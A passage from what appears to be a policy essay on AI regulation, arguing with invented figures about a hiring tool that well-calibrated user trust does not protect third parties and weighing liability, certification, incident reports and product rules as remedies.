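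A compulsory fee would be hard to combine with a voluntary scheme, because firms that didn't want a certificate would object to paying for one. A voluntary scheme also risks attracting the less trustworthy firms, as TRUSTe did. Customers can reduce this risk by refusing to buy uncertified products. Connecticut may provide some early evidence, since a law signed in June 2026 created a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify AI systems.

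### When someone else bears the harm

Better-calibrated users don't always make other people safer. Suppose an employer's AI tool wrongly rejects 10% of applicants. Using it saves $20 per applicant in staff time. Each wrong rejection costs the employer $50 and the applicant $2,000. (These numbers are invented.)

A manager who knows the tool's exact error rate will still use it, because it saves her firm $20 per applicant and costs the firm only $5 in lost talent. The applicants lose $200 each on average and have no say in whether she uses the tool. Her trust is perfectly calibrated (a = 0, b = 1), but a grade or an accuracy score would not protect the applicants unless she cared about their losses.

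Liability could change her decision by making the firm pay for those losses. If it always paid in full, the tool would be worth using only with an error rate below about 1%. But if rejected applicants discovered and proved the error only 5% of the time, the firm would expect to pay just $10 per applicant. Adding the $5 in lost talent would bring its cost to $15, still less than the $20 the tool saves. For harms that are hard to trace, a rule therefore has to regulate the product itself, for example by requiring tests for wrongful rejections and banning tools that fail them.

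Certification and incident reports can also help, and neither depends on the manager's trust. Certification can work if a bad result keeps the product off the market or out of public contracts, and incident reports can work if a regulator reads them and can order repairs.

Calibration protects third parties when they share a danger with the user. A driver who understands that her car can't drive itself is more likely to watch the road, which also makes pedestrians safer. The British marketing rule can therefore protect people who never see a car advertisement.

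Making trust follow reliability does not protect against people who want to cause harm. A criminal who knows exactly which AI model is best at breaking into computers is more dangerous than one who has to guess. To reduce that risk, developers have to make the model refuse harmful requests, restrict who can use it, or not release it.
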